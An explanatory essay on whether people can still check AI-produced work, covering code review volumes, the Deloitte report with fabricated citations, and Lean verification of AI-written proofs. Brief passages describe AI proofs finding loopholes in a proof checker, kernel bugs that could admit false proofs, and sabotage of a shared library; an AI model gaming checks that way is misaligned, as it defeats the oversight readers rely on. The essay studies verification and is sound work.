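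AI can also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI detection did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result. In a much larger trial that Fan describes, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had people practise empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. Across 968 participants, skills improved by about one standard deviation. These participants did the work themselves and the AI checked it, whereas many people at their jobs have AI do the work and then check it themselves.

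The design of an AI tutor matters too. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people using an AI system built for practice learned more than people using a plain assistant (d = 0.56, 95% CI 0.10 to 1.05). The study measured learning immediately afterwards. Both groups had AI, so the result doesn't show that either learned more than they would have without it.

### Checking without doing

Even if AI does most of the work, people might still learn to check it through practice. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, compared students who mostly reviewed code with students who wrote it. They asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an AI agent that edited their code directly and showed them each change to accept or reject. Others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

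The students with the agent built more accurate websites in less time but understood their own code much less well (d > 0.80). Among them, beginners produced code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood less of it.

The experiment doesn't rule out that people can learn to understand code by reviewing it. The students didn't know that anyone would ask them about their code, and many had little reason to read it closely. Those who let the agent make changes automatically tended to understand the least. The students might have learned a lot more if they'd had a reason to read the code closely and feedback on what they had missed.

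Developers may also have other ways to understand code they didn't write, such as the shared team conventions that *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes. If all of a team's programs are organised the same way, a reviewer knows where to look and may notice when something is out of place. But somebody still has to know enough to choose good conventions and see when the AI has broken them.

Whether people can still check work they can no longer do probably depends on how similar the two skills are. To find a cancer that an AI missed, a radiologist has to read the mammogram, just as they would without AI. If they lose that skill, they can't check the AI either. But people can test a program without knowing how to write it. One developer interviewed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar tools, and could check how it behaved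 but not its code.

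## What happens when AI output grows faster than the capacity to check it?

A county could keep all its skilled checkers and still fall behind, because AI greatly increases the amount of work they have to check. Catalini and colleagues argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking will fall behind across the economy, because more computing power keeps making AI work cheaper while checking still takes human time. They expect firms to release a lot of AI output unchecked, and the best checkers to end up in a few large firms. Evidence from software partly supports the first prediction, but there is little evidence yet on the second.

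### Two costs and four kinds of work

The model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. In its simplest form, the cost of having an AI do task *i* is:

c_A(i) = i/K

K is the available computing power, adjusted for how much knowledge the AI can draw on. The cost of checking the result is:

c_H(i) = w t(i)/S

Here *w* is the going wage, t(i) is how long the truth about the result takes to come out, and *S* is the checker's experience. A firm gives a task to an AI when c_A is less than *w*, and can afford to check the result when c_H is less than its checking budget, *B*. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

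Suppose *w* is 1, K is 0.4, and a county can check half of the tasks at every level of difficulty. The last two columns show what happens when K doubles.

| Zone | Cheap for AI? | Affordable to check? | Example | Share of tasks at first | Share after K doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Adding up collision records | 20% | 40% |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | A ten-year road-safety strategy | 20% | 40% |
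| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a traffic light | 30% | 10% |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Settling an old dispute between two towns | 30% | 10% |

The county can check twice as much AI work as before, but the amount it can't check has also doubled. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In this example, the gap rises from −10 to +30 percentage points. The size of the Runaway Risk zone is a better warning sign, because a fifth of all tasks were already in that zone when the gap was negative.

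These formulas imply that AI can eventually do every task cheaply as computing power (K) grows, and that people can check more with bigger budgets, more experience or faster feedback. But the formulas are assumptions, and so are the wage, the budget and the growth of computing power. In the formulas, the gap between what AI can do and what people can check widens because computing power lowers the cost of doing a task but not the cost of checking it. If computing power also gave people faster ways to check, such as better tests or trustworthy AI reviewers, the gap might not widen.

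The checking formula is a particularly strong assumption. An error in the collision totals might show up within a day, while the results of a strategy might take five years to appear. Under the formula, the strategy would therefore take the same checker about 1,800 times as much effort to check. That may be reasonable for guaranteeing that the strategy works, but finding its errors could take far less effort. For example, a statistician might see in an afternoon that it relies on a bad comparison.

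In another respect the model is too optimistic. It measures the harmful output that firms release as:

harmful output = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

*L* is the amount of AI work released, *s* is the share of it that people can afford to check, and τ is how closely the AI does what people want. If a county releases 1,000 pieces of work, can afford to check half of them, and τ is 0.9, then a tenth of the other 500, or 50 pieces, are harmful. This calculation assumes that everything people can afford to check is safe. But in the dermatology study, physicians considered every answer CORA gave and still ended up wrong in about two-thirds of the cases where CORA was wrong.

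### Where the experts go

Catalini and colleagues also consider a firm that chooses how much to spend on checking by minimising the sum of that spending and its expected liability, which is the harmful output multiplied by what each unit of it costs the firm. The firm checks more when liability is higher or when it releases more AI work, and less when the AI is better. If nobody makes it pay for errors, it checks as little as it can.

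Experts would therefore probably go to fields such as health care, finance and defence, where mistakes do serious damage or regulators are strict. Even there, firms would have to check only samples, because experts couldn't keep up with all the output. Elsewhere, firms would release much of their AI work without an expert checking it.

On this argument, customers will pay for guaranteed results once almost anyone can produce the work. Anyone offering a guarantee needs enough money to cover failures, so top experts may cluster in a few "underwriters of record". Other customers would receive work without a strong guarantee.

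Catalini and colleagues only sketch this last prediction. They leave its formal treatment to a later version of the paper, and their core model does not compare large and small firms. Clustering is plausible where one failure could bankrupt a small firm, but small medical and engineering practices already use professional insurance to help them carry serious risks, and small firms of AI checkers might do the same.

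Expert pay could also make checking unaffordable. Suppose pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5. An expert with four times the experience then earns eight times as much but works only four times as fast, so each check costs twice as much. This is hard to reconcile with the core model, where a loss of experience makes checking more expensive. If pay rises this steeply, less experienced checkers are cheaper per check, although they may miss more.

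### What reviewers of code actually reviewed

Software is a good place to test the first prediction, because companies keep records of who reviewed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had asked them to use AI to double their number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. Ten months later, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month per active developer. The researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest came from AI.

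The company also had more active developers, so the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

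Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of the number of changes in each group:

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a human | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the median change had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

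The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring, but developers reverse a change only if somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best solution. The figure doesn't reflect undiscovered security holes or code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for changes overall. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to start fixing a bug than to start a new feature.

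He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they can't rule out slower damage. Experts could check for it by examining a random sample of changes from before and after the target, without knowing which were which.

Other evidence is mixed. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes a survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Organisations that used more AI delivered software faster but less stably, although AI may not have caused the instability. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers' answers did not support the idea that AI review removes the problem of volume. Interviews suggested that teams turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to review.

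### From code to finished software

If people can't keep up with AI, unfinished work might pile up instead of going out unchecked. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looked for such a backlog among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The figures below show estimated activity with all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, as a multiple of activity without them.

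| Lines of code | Files changed | Commits (saved sets of edits) | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output at one stage is multiplied by A, output at the next is multiplied by:

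[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one, and ρ depends on how easily more code can make up for scarce human effort. The researchers' estimates imply that ρ is −3, which means it can't do so easily. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent.

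This fits a shortage of checkers, but the data don't measure checking directly. The steepest drop is between lines of code and files, before a reviewer would normally see the work. Developers might also put twice as many improvements to a project into each release, which would keep the number of releases flat even if nothing was waiting for review.

The two models also treat unreviewed work differently. In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI output that needs human review is useless until it gets that review. In Catalini and colleagues' model, firms release it anyway. The company that He and colleagues studied looks more like the second model. By the end of the study period, 32 percent of changes had no human review, and only about 15 percent were never added to the company's code. So at least one change in six was added without human review, although many of those had an AI review.

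### The burden of checking

Office work leaves fewer records. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66 percent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. They may have done so once or every day, for something as minor as a lunch invitation or as serious as a legal memo.

Karen Feigh's article, which the Kansas Press Association republished from the news site The Conversation, describes why people might skip checking AI output. Rare errors are easy to miss, just as airport screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones. Once an error is found, somebody has to correct it and check again, and people are less likely to fix a mistake when fixing it takes more work. Checking can also feel pointless, since hours of it may show only that nothing was wrong.

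Suppose a county memo takes eight hours to write without AI. An AI drafts it in minutes, but checking the draft takes five hours, and there is a 40 percent chance of errors that take another three hours to correct and recheck. The checked memo takes about 6.2 hours on average, so AI saves less than two hours, compared with nearly eight if nobody checks the draft. A manager who counts only finished memos will think the employee who skips the check is the better worker.

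Feigh warns that studies have not shown a universal "tax" from checking. Some office workers have become more productive with AI, while experienced developers in one trial took 19 percent longer with it but believed they had been faster. The developers used tools from early 2025, so the result may not apply to current ones. Feigh recommends measuring the cost of the whole process, including checking, and giving people who answer for AI-assisted work the time, training and authority to check it.

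Without that support, the best reviewers might leave. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, worry that employers would replace them with junior colleagues who trust AI more and approve its work quickly. The number of reviews might then look adequate while their quality declined.

### An unchecked report reaches a government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which it uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The report was meant to give the department an independent check on whether the system behind the framework was working as intended.

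The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations put the 237-page report on its website in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, told the media that it was "full of fabricated references", according to Newsday. Letters released by the department show that a journalist passed on an academic's concerns on 22 August. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford on six pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. It also gave the wrong title for a real article and, according to the complaint, used it to support a point that the article didn't make.

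Deloitte had used generative AI to complete citations and summarise a court case, and accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but complained that Deloitte had not told it that AI had caused the citation errors. It demanded the final payment of A$97,587.11 back, and Deloitte agreed. Lockey and Gillespie say the report cost A$440,000, so the refund was about 22 percent of the price. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes".

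Deloitte corrected the report after a review led by its chief risk officer, and said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed. Deloitte called the review independent, but a company that checks its own work isn't independent in the sense NASA uses. Outsiders can look up the citations in a library but can't easily repeat the analysis of the government's computer system, so the corrections give the public little evidence about whether the conclusions were right.

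The case also complicates the prediction about underwriters. Deloitte has the money and reputation to stand behind its work, but that did not ensure a proper check. A large firm needs a reason to assign its experts to a particular job, and the risk of losing a fifth of the fee may not be enough. Still, this is one report, and people know about it because somebody caught the errors.

### One check can serve many readers

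Rudge's discovery also supports the best reply to Catalini and colleagues. When thousands of people use the same report, one competent reader can find the errors and tell everyone else. A society might therefore manage with few checkers, as long as they check the outputs that many people use.

A simple calculation shows how much difference the number of readers makes. A check is worth doing when:

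n × e × d × H > C

Here *n* is the number of readers, *e* is the chance of a serious error, *d* is the chance that the check finds it, H is the harm the error would do to each reader, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an error that would cost each reader $40, and the check finds half of such errors. The check is then worth $2 per reader, so a $2,000 check pays for itself with more than 1,000 readers. For a single reader, $2 pays for only a minute or two of an expert's time.

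Someone has to pay for checking, and a firm may not pay for a check that mostly benefits others. Suppose the $2,000 check would prevent $5,000 of expected harm, but the firm that could do it would suffer only a fifth of that harm. The check is worth $1,000 to the firm, so the firm doesn't do it. Catalini and colleagues argue more generally that firms check too little unless liability rules make them pay for more of the harm, because each firm bears the full cost of its checking while others share the benefits. Even when an output is widely used and enough people could check it, there is no guarantee that one of them will.

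The checker also needs access. Thousands of customers may depend on the code that He and colleagues studied, and one good review of a change protects all of them. But the customers can't read that code, so they rely on the company to have somebody review it.

### Answers that only one person sees

The reply is weakest for answers written for one person. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice the landlord must give, and the chatbot answers using details from the lease. Nobody else sees the answer, so no housing lawyer will come across it and warn the tenant. If 10,000 tenants ask, they may get 10,000 different answers, and checking one does little for the other tenants.

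Before AI, a tenants' group might have written one leaflet for every tenant and paid a lawyer to check it. The leaflet would have fitted each case less well than a personal answer from AI, but everyone who read it would have benefited from the lawyer's check. If people replace leaflets with personal answers, they lose that shared check, even if the answers are right more often.

Researchers can still check the chatbot as a whole by asking it 1,000 tenancy questions with known answers and publishing how often it is wrong. This can reveal failures that no single user would notice, as the test of the Epic Sepsis Model did. But if the chatbot is wrong 5 percent of the time, about 500 of the 10,000 tenants will get a wrong answer, and the test won't identify which tenants those are.

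Many outputs fall between a public report and a private answer. The county's speed-limit memo affects every resident and the whole council may read it, but the planner may be the only person who looks at the collision records. Software is moving in this direction too. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in several of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. A growing share of the new apps attracted almost no users. Some of these apps may be poor and others just hard to find, but either way they have few users who might notice mistakes.

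## Who can check an AI-generated mathematical proof?

Mathematics is the best case for checking AI output mechanically. A program can do most of the work of checking a proof, and one good check serves everyone who builds on the theorem. That may be thousands of people, whereas few may ever look closely at the code of a new app. A person still has to make sure that the program checked the right theorem, and for some recent results very few people can do this.

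OpenAI announced results from an internal AI model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026). According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the 722 manuscripts covered 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Three is a small share of the total, but it reflects only errors found within a day.

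Human referees can take months to find a gap in a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts how Andrew Wiles presented a proof of that theorem in June 1993. After several mathematicians had checked it intensively for two months, one of them asked a question that few people in the world could have asked, and it exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year to fix it.

### How a proof assistant works

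*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked, nearly always with a computer, down to the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. The program that does the checking is a proof assistant, and Lean is the one most mathematicians use.

Suppose a student wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They need a definition (a number is even if it is 2*k* for some whole number *k*), a statement (if *m* and *n* are even, so is *m* + *n*) and a proof (if *m* = 2*j* and *n* = 2*k*, then *m* + *n* = 2(*j* + *k*)). The student writes all three in Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or the basic axioms. The kernel would reject the proof if the student wrote 2*jk* instead of 2(*j* + *k*).

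The kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it. An AI can try a thousand bad arguments without harm because the kernel accepts only one that works. AI systems can also review proofs written in ordinary language, but their judgments may be wrong. Lean would have caught a sign error like the one in OpenAI's manuscripts, but none of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code.

About 45 percent of the 722 did. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives four questions to ask before believing such a paper.

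| Question | What could go wrong | What the checker mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper? | The code proves something different or easier | Skill, and time if there are many definitions |
| Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it? | Lean reports an error, or the computer runs out of memory | Equipment |
| Does the code prove that statement? | The proof has a gap or relies on an extra assumption | Access to the code, and a standard tool |
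| Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel? | The kernel accepts a false proof | Equipment, in the form of other kernels |

### Has the AI proved the right theorem?

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false. It lets *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

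Lean accepts the statement, because a false statement can still be clear, but it rejects any attempted proof of it. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how the same slip could mislead people. An AI asked to settle Fermat's Last Theorem might use the version with zero and return a formally certified proof that the theorem is false. The kernel would have checked the proof correctly, and only a person who read the statement would notice the mistake.

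A mathematician who knows Lean would see this one quickly. Other statements are much harder to read because Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users share and human experts review, doesn't yet contain the definitions they need. Buzzard's Xena Project post gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, which took more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state in Lean.

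An even larger case is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom has proved it in Lean. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. At 50 lines an hour, a reader would need nearly three working weeks to read those definitions, and would have to know both group theory and Lean. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

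He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This makes sense, since a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably leave the real group off the list, making the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad could make the theorem easier to prove than it should be, so a successful proof doesn't rule out every mistake.

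Sometimes the Lean code doesn't contain the main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, or 13 percent. One paper contains a purported proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't prove the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered the whole paper, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

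Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, two computer scientists, think this problem undermines the whole approach. They argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the argument to OpenAI's release. One of their examples is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces:

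V − E + F = 2

Here V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. V − E + F is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 for a cube, but 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame. Euler had no way to exclude such shapes in 1750, and mathematicians spent the next hundred years working out which solids the formula applies to.

Lean would probably have helped with this. If the definition of a solid had allowed picture frames, the kernel would have rejected any proof of the formula, and somebody would have had to find out why. Too narrow a definition is more dangerous. If it allowed only cubes, the formula would be true and the kernel would accept a short proof of it. DeMillo and Lipton are right that a person has to catch this mistake. But they also predict that for interesting theorems the arguments over definitions will never end, and that formal provers will always report failure. The formal proof of Fermat's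 Last Theorem contradicts that.

Small projects can have the same problem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the AI agents that write a website applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen sentences on the pages claimed more than the files proved. AI agents also did the reading, so they may have missed others.

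### A proof too big for a laptop

In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. Dozens of copies of the model worked together and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof. He put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. When he tried to compile it, he quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

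Buzzard had the skill to check the proof and access to every line of the code. He had been leading his own project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, so hardly anyone was better prepared. But he lacked a large enough machine, and Anthropic, whose work he was checking, provided one. This isn't ideal by NASA's standard of independence. However, Anthropic has published the proof, and cloud companies rent out machines of this size by the hour, so a university could repeat the check without Anthropic's help.

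The statement was not a problem here because Mathlib already had its own version of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a program called a comparator confirmed that Claude's proof proves exactly that version. The proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which answers Buzzard's third question. Lean lets authors mark an unfinished step with a placeholder or add their own assumptions, and either could hide a gap in the argument. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that a one-line command lists every assumption a theorem depends on, including any placeholders.

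Lean's developers advise using the comparator whenever a proof might be malicious. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. An AI trying hard to get a proof accepted can find a loophole by accident as easily as a dishonest person can find one on purpose.

### Who checks the kernel?

Lean can be relied on to reject false proofs only if its kernel, the part that checks them, is correct. In August 2026, Lean's developers reported a bug in the kernel that could have caused it to accept a false proof.

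By October, Lean users had several other ways to check a proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, describes a command that runs a proof through the official kernel and four others. If a false proof had one chance in 1,000 of getting past any one kernel, and the kernels failed independently, it would have one chance in a million of getting past two. Real kernels are less independent, because their developers may copy the same design or make the same mistake. DeMillo and Lipton report that an outside checker had earlier missed the same errors as the official one.

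One of the new kernels, con-leche, is meant to deal with this more directly, through a mathematical proof that it is consistent. Roughly, the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true of some collection of objects in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If set theory has no contradictions, con-leche can't accept a proof of something contradictory, so programming mistakes in the kernel itself are no longer a worry. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean.

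The compiler, which turns con-leche's source code into a program a computer can run, could still have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language with its own compiler, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. A false proof would probably get past both kernels only if the two compilers or their supporting software had the same bug, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

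DeMillo and Lipton would call this an infinite regress, because each checker needs another checker. The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, so a bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a mistake through there too. But DeMillo and Lipton are wrong to include the AI model among the things a mathematician has to trust, because the kernel checks the finished proof, however the AI produced it. A user still has to trust some software and hardware, but this is far less to trust than a 13-million-line proof and the AI that wrote it.

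Shared libraries are a more serious worry. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one false theorem in a library could let someone prove whatever they liked. This becomes more likely as AI systems add millions of lines that nobody reads. However, once developers fix a bug, anyone can rerun all the old proofs, whereas nobody could ask human referees to reread fifty years of journals because one of them made a mistake.

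Most proofs are quick to check. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The very largest proofs, which people are least able to read, are currently also the hardest to check with a second kernel. De Moura says that the current way of running additional kernels doesn't scale to these proofs, one of which is already more than 50 million lines long.

### Correct but hard to understand

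OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows that people can check a proof without understanding most of it. The model found solutions that break down in finite time, and OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside a written one. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls the written proof mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean proof still settled whether the result was correct.

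Many mathematicians are unhappy about results like this even when they accept them as correct. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that academic mathematics is about understanding, and that answers without it are worth much less than outsiders think. He says AI solutions are often cryptic, badly motivated and needlessly complicated, and calls such work "math slop", though he says it may contain important new ideas. He illustrates the problem with a case that doesn't involve AI, Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of a well-known conjecture in number theory. Other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand the proof, and Cohn points out that even if it is valid, it hasn't had the impact one would hope for.

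Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a related complaint in a declaration that Tao published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they regard solving a problem as a sign that somebody has gained an insight, and they worry that companies are pursuing solutions rather than insight. Mathematicians also give students problems to develop their skills, and a large number of AI solutions could use up those problems without anybody learning much from them.

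DeMillo and Lipton argue that a machine-checked proof nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and that its usefulness is "effectively zero". They challenge AI companies to pick one theorem and send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain the result and answer questions from the floor.

Having someone defend the proof before an audience would be a good test of whether anybody understands it, but a poor test of whether it is correct, because a speaker's charm or clumsiness can sway the audience regardless of whether the argument is right. Knowing only whether a conjecture is true or false can also be valuable. Someone who has spent ten years trying to prove a conjecture would like to know that it is false, even if the reason is ugly.

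Still, the loss of understanding could eventually affect checking too. Mathematicians have long relied on what Klowden and Tao call the "smell" of an argument, an experienced reader's sense of whether it is likely to work, before or instead of going through it line by line. Klowden and Tao warn that AI could produce "odorless" proofs, which look well written but don't give the reader that sense. Lean code makes up for this where it exists, but more than half of OpenAI's manuscripts have none. A referee has to read the arguments in those manuscripts, and may not be able to judge them by smell.

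The people who can tell whether 5,600 lines of definitions describe the right groups also learned to do so by working on groups. If AI solves the problems students would have practised on, there may be fewer such people in twenty years. Nobody has measured this in mathematics, but it would fit the experiments in which learners who let an AI do the work learned less.

### From a week per page to a few hours per paper

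Until recently, formalizing a proof was too laborious for nearly everyone. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* cites a 2005 estimate that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about 40 hours. Cook assumes that a page of a research paper takes 20 times as much work because it is denser. At that rate, formalizing OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have taken 132,800 hours (166 × 40 × 20), but OpenAI did it in 17 hours.

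The factor of 20 is a guess, but even without it the paper would have taken a person more than three years of full-time work. The comparison is more informative about speed than about cost, because a large number of processors may have been running throughout the seventeen hours. Anthropic's Fermat proof used about six billion tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of AI output, which would cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. That is cheap for a famous theorem but far beyond most mathematicians' budgets.

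Smaller formalization projects are feasible with modest resources. Using three personal Claude subscriptions, Anthropic's researchers took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives an account from outside the AI companies. Mitchell Taylor took a Lean course in autumn 2025, missed several lectures, and says he was probably the worst student in the class. He says about ten hours of teaching was enough for him to check later that an AI had formalized his papers correctly. In February 2026 a collaborator suggested trying AI formalization, and within a month they had two joint papers in Lean. More than a dozen colleagues have since done the same with their own papers. One of them had never used Lean before March but became fluent within weeks.

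This happened quickly. Klowden and Tao wrote earlier in 2026 that formalizing a proof typically took five to ten times as long as writing it and was still too tedious to do routinely.

Taylor's colleagues are probably keener than most, and they had the easiest version of the job. An author who checks their own paper already knows what the theorem is supposed to say, so they can compare it with the Lean statement fairly quickly. This is not independent verification, since the author made the output. But once the Lean code is public, a referee can run the proof and spend their time checking the statement, which could save weeks of work on a hundred-page paper.

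Avigad and colleagues are enthusiastic about formal proof but warn against doing it carelessly. When a company used AI to finish a formalization that a group of mathematicians was working on, the group found cleaning up the AI's code more trouble than starting again. Avigad and colleagues also think Claude's Fermat proof probably has little lasting value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem and the code would be hard to build on. Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib. The quality of the code matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a proof is right than to someone who wants to use it for new mathematics.

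### Does Lean spread checking or concentrate it?

For most theorems, Lean lets more people check a proof. In 1993, checking a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months of work by some of the world's best number theorists. Today anyone who can rent a big enough computer can check one, and a teenager can understand the theorem's statement. Buzzard had trouble with computer memory, but that was a minor problem that money could solve.

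A computer can check the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but very few people could say with confidence that the definitions are right. A Lean-checked theorem is therefore hard to verify when its statement, including the definitions behind it, is long and difficult. The length of the proof mostly affects how large a computer is needed. Ordinary papers that use concepts already in Mathlib have become much easier for outsiders to check. When the concepts are new, checking still depends on a few specialists, who now need to know Lean as well.

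This could improve as Mathlib grows. Once experts have reviewed a definition, every later theorem can use it without another review. But this makes everyone depend on Mathlib's reviewers, and Klowden and Tao mention that someone could sabotage mathematics by subtly changing a key definition in such a library. AI also writes definitions much faster than people can review them. Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library behind the classification proof, is already larger than Mathlib.

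Taylor's method for writing formal proofs requires a subscription to a leading AI model, which only a few companies make. A mathematician who loses access can still check every existing formal proof, because Lean and its kernels don't need an AI. But formalizing a new paper would go back to taking months.

Little of this applies to the county's speed-limit memo. Lean could prove that the script counts every collision, including those with a blank severity field, if somebody thought to state that as a requirement. It couldn't prove that lower speed limits reduce injuries, because that depends on what happens on the streets.

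Even in mathematics, work that people could check may go unchecked. On 12 November, five weeks after OpenAI's release, Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet worked through all four questions. Nothing was stopping anyone from doing so, and he expected the papers to pass.

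## Can AI systems do the checking for people?

A program like Lean can't check most documents, but another AI can read them and look for mistakes. In December 2025, Cunningham predicted that people would start attaching a checklist of AI reviews to documents they publish. A blog post might open with a small table in which Claude, Gemini and GPT each confirm that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent, the central idea is new and the writing is readable. A reader wouldn't need to know the subject to use the table.

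Mathematicians and programmers already check work with proof assistants and automatic tests, and Cunningham expects automatic checking to spread as language models get better at judging correctness. An AI could compare a tax return with each tax rule, or a hospital's infection plan with the official protocols. Unknown authors might gain the most. Cunningham thinks AI could make reputation matter less, because readers who can easily find out how good a paper is have less reason to care who wrote it. Many people expect reputation to matter more, because nobody has time to read everything.

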